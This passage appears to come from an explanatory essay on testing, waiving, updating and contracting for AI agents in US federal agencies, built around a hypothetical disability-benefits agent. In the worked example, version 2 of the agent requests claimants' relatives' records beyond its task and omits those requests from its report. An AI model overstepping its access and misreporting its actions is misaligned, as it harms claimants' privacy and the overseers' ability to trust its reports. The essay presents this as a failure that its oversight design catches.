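The memo sets no threshold, so an agency could test an agent thoroughly, find a high error rate and still accept the risk. The internal reviewer can comment but cannot block deployment. The memo also encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for the mission accept the risk, and those officials may be the ones who most want the system.

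The memo allows an agency without access to the model to send its evaluation data to the vendor and receive the results. This method would also weaken the disability agency's gate, because the vendor would see the test claims. To keep them secret, the agency should use the memo's other method, which is to query the agent directly.

If a high-impact use does not follow the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI. But the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not enforce this duty using the memo alone.

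### Waivers and other exits

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system. Under Vought's memo, a waiver works as follows:

1. The officer assesses the risks of that system in its setting. The officer must then find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.
2. The officer reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary with its reasons, as far as the law allows.
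3. The officer certifies every year that the waiver is still valid, and may revoke it at any time.

The officer may not delegate this power. These limits are stricter than any the Pentagon's January strategy placed on its waiver board. Still, the same officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and a large enough backlog of disability claims might count as an unacceptable impediment.

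An agency can also avoid the practices without a waiver by deciding that its AI is not a principal basis for a decision. An official then has to notify the chief AI officer in writing. If a caseworker signs each of the disability agent's decisions, the agency might argue that the caseworker is the one deciding. That would be a poor argument if the caseworkers approve hundreds of decisions a day without opening the files. Under the memo, AI can also be high-impact even with human oversight.

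Pilots are exempt too, if they are of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible. The disability agency's office trial, with 100 claims a day for 20 working days, would fit the "limited scale and duration" description well. But the memo sets no maximum size or length, so an agency could keep extending a pilot until thousands of people depended on it.

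### What agencies reported in 2026

Civilian agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They classed 12%, or roughly 430, as high-impact. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that are presumed high-impact under the memo but that the agency decided were not.

Many agencies explained such a decision by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for their actions. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the figures, calls that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to determine.

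Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using the systems. Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done:

- Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.
- The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
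- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Department of Energy relabelled two uses, both involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which exempted them.
- At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor published an update.

Relabelling a system can be justified. An assistant that helps staff write emails probably shouldn't be subject to the same rules as one that ends disability payments. But an outsider who sees only the new label can't tell whether the change corrected a mistake or was made to avoid the rules.

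Hardly any agency reported a waiver. The Department of Energy reported one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the tool did not need a waiver because the department did not class it as high-impact. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report their waivers, so the low number is probably not just an oversight. Agencies may be complying, or they may find it easier to relabel a system than to justify a waiver in public.

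Disputes about the labels continued after the deadline. In August the government's personnel office said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April, and in September its inspector general called for better classification, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. In October *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that Homeland Security had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

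### A pass covers one version

A test result applies to one version of a system, doing one job, with certain tools and permissions. M-25-21 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to plan to reassess a system after a "significant modification", which includes changes to how they use it as well as to the software. A modification is significant if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. The definition is sensible, but somebody has to decide whether a change meets it, and the developer usually knows about the change first.

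GSA's new contract clause for large language models took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must report within seven calendar days any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance. The government may run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service.

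The disability agency would need earlier notice. If the developer reported a harmful change seven days after making it, the agent would already have decided 10,000 claims. The developer would also have no duty to report a change it sincerely believed to be an improvement, even though an update that made the agent more accurate overall could make it worse at reading psychiatric records.

The agency can avoid arguments about which changes are material by listing the triggers for a new test in a schedule to the contract:

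| Change | What the agency does before using it |
|---|---|
| New wording in letters | Runs the old and new versions on the same claims and checks that the decisions match |
| New standing instructions, or further training | Repeats the test on 120,000 settled claims |
| New tool or permission | Has outside testers look for misuse, and repeats the office trial |
| New underlying model | Repeats all the tests |
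| New benefit rules, or a new kind of claim | Tests the agent on claims of that kind which caseworkers have decided |
| No change for six months | Rechecks a random sample of recent decisions |

The last row covers changes outside the software, such as a new illness or a new medical form. The agent can keep running during that check because the agent itself has not changed.

The supply of test claims limits how often the developer can update the agent. A full test needs 120,000 new claims and the agency settles only about 82,000 in 60 days, so it could run a test about every three months, which is too slow for a 60-day update cycle. In each test, caseworkers would also have to recheck the roughly 6,000 claims where the agent ended payments, because the agent would have made many of the original decisions.

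### Fixing a version and going back to it

The contract should require the developer not to change the approved version between tests. If the agent runs on the agency's computers, technicians can check this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. If it runs on the developer's computers, the agency can submit the same few hundred old claims every night and watch for a shift in the answers. This check is weaker, because answers vary by chance and a small change to the model might not affect the answers to those claims.

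Freezing the agent at one version also preserves that version's faults. If someone discovers a security hole, the agency can often suspend the agent until a repair has passed testing, but only if it still has caseworkers who can take over. Otherwise it must either keep running the agent with the hole or install an untested repair.

A new version that passes its tests should still start with a small share of claims. Suppose an update makes the agent misread a common form and wrongly end payments in one of every 500 claims, and the test claims are too old to include that form. At full use, the agent would harm four people every working day. If it first handled 100 claims a day for 20 days, it would make about four such errors, with a 98% chance of at least one. The caseworkers check each of these decisions before it takes effect, so an attentive one would catch the error before anyone lost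 money.

The agency can widen the agent's permissions gradually too. The agent might only read files at first, then draft letters for a caseworker to send, and later send routine letters itself.

Restoring the earlier version is the quickest remedy when a new one fails, but the developer has to keep the old version working. AI companies regularly retire old models, so the contract should require the developer to keep each approved version available for a fixed period after its replacement. The agency should also log which version decided each claim. Restoring the old version stops new errors, but people whose payments were wrongly ended by the new version still need to receive the money they missed.

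If no earlier version is safe, the agency has to go back to using caseworkers. After a termination for cause, GSA's clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, or $12.5 million on a $50 million order. If the agency had let its caseworkers go and needed $40 million to restore the old service, the developer would pay less than a third of that, even if all of it counted as decommissioning.

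### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

The FDA regulates medical devices as well as drugs, including AI software that reads scans. Manufacturers once had to choose between leaving such software as it was and applying again for each significant update. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some future changes along with the original product, through a "predetermined change control plan". For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the process would run as follows:

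1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software to read images from a new type of scanner.
2. It sets out the method for each change: the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, the results a new version must achieve, and how it will tell hospitals about the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.
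4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device and can authorise both.
5. The manufacturer later makes a listed change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, it can release the update without another application.
6. If the version fails, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan, such as using the software to look for tumours, needs a new application.

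The plan sets the threshold before anyone knows how the update will perform, and the regulator doesn't have to repeat a full review for each routine change. Its weakness is that the manufacturer both runs the tests in step 5 and judges the results. The FDA can inspect the records and act against a company that departs from its plan, but by then hospitals may have used the update for months.

The disability agency can copy the plan without this weakness, because it already has its own test claims and examiner. Its schedule of triggers would serve as the first half of the plan, and the developer would add the updates it expects in the first year. This works best for narrow changes, such as retraining on newer claims. Nobody can say much about an underlying model that the supplier has not yet built, so the agency should treat the system as new when that model arrives.

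### Duties that continue after a pass

A bill in the US Senate would make large AI contractors keep reporting to the Pentagon for as long as they supply it. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, are its sponsors. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the main duties, which would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more:

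- Disclose security practices, who has access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took unprompted actions.
- Certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.
- Report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering them.
- Report material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

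The defense secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. The bill was a proposal on October 8, 2026, and Congress does not appear to have acted on it since.

The duty to disclose worrying behaviour would give the Pentagon evidence that a test before deployment cannot provide. But the seven-day reporting period starts only when the company concludes that the behaviour is material, so a company that investigates slowly has longer to report. If the developer updated its model every 60 days, a 90-day certificate could still be valid after the version it described had been replaced.

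Which contracts the bill covers would depend on how the rules measure a contract's value. If only committed money counted, OpenAI's 2025 agreement would fall far below the threshold despite its $200 million ceiling.

As Vincent describes the bill, it creates duties to report, not a duty on the Pentagon to suspend a model after a bad report. A contract can add that consequence. The disability agency could include a ninth paragraph in its clause:

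"A Pass covers only the version, tools, permissions and tasks that the Examiner approved. The Developer will describe any change 30 days in advance. The Agent will not decide real claims with that change until the Agency has completed the steps in the schedule and the Examiner has issued a new Pass. The Developer will keep each approved version available for 12 months after its replacement. It will report any suspected wrongful ending of payments or hidden use of records within 72 hours of first suspecting it, and the Agency will suspend the Agent if the Examiner tells it to. The Agency may waive a step only with the Examiner's written consent and for no more than 30 days, and it will publish its reasons."

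The reporting period starts when the developer suspects a problem, which leaves it less room to delay. Requiring the examiner's consent prevents the project manager from waiving a test to meet a launch date. The agency and the developer could still agree to amend the contract, so the claimants' organisation should have the same right to challenge a waiver as it has to challenge a Pass.

### An update to the disability agent

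Suppose the agent has worked well for six months when the developer offers version 2. It uses a new underlying model and can read a hospital record format that version 1 always refers to caseworkers. It also needs permission to request records directly from hospitals. The new model alone triggers every test in the schedule.

The agent passed its original test at the first attempt, so the agency still has the 120,000 claims it had reserved for a retry. Version 2 wrongly ends payments in eight of these claims, within the limit of 12. But outside testers find that version 2 twice requested the records of a claimant's relatives and left the requests out of its report. The examiner refuses a Pass, and version 1 stays in use.

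The developer removes the permission to request records and submits version 2 again. The agent now has less information, which could change its decisions, so the agency repeats the large test as well. It draws the claims from the 250,000 it has settled since launch. This time the testers find no hidden use of records, and the agent makes nine errors. The office trial goes well, and the agency gives version 2 more claims each week until it handles all 2,000 a day.

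Three days later, a caseworker notices that a hospital group has rearranged its form and that version 2 is reading old test results as new ones. That afternoon the agency returns to version 1, which sends the group's files to caseworkers as before. The log shows that version 2 decided 6,000 claims in those three days and ended payments in about 300 of them. The agency immediately restores all of these payments, then reviews the files. Some recipients no longer qualify and will receive money for a few extra weeks, but nobody has to miss a rent payment while waiting for the review.
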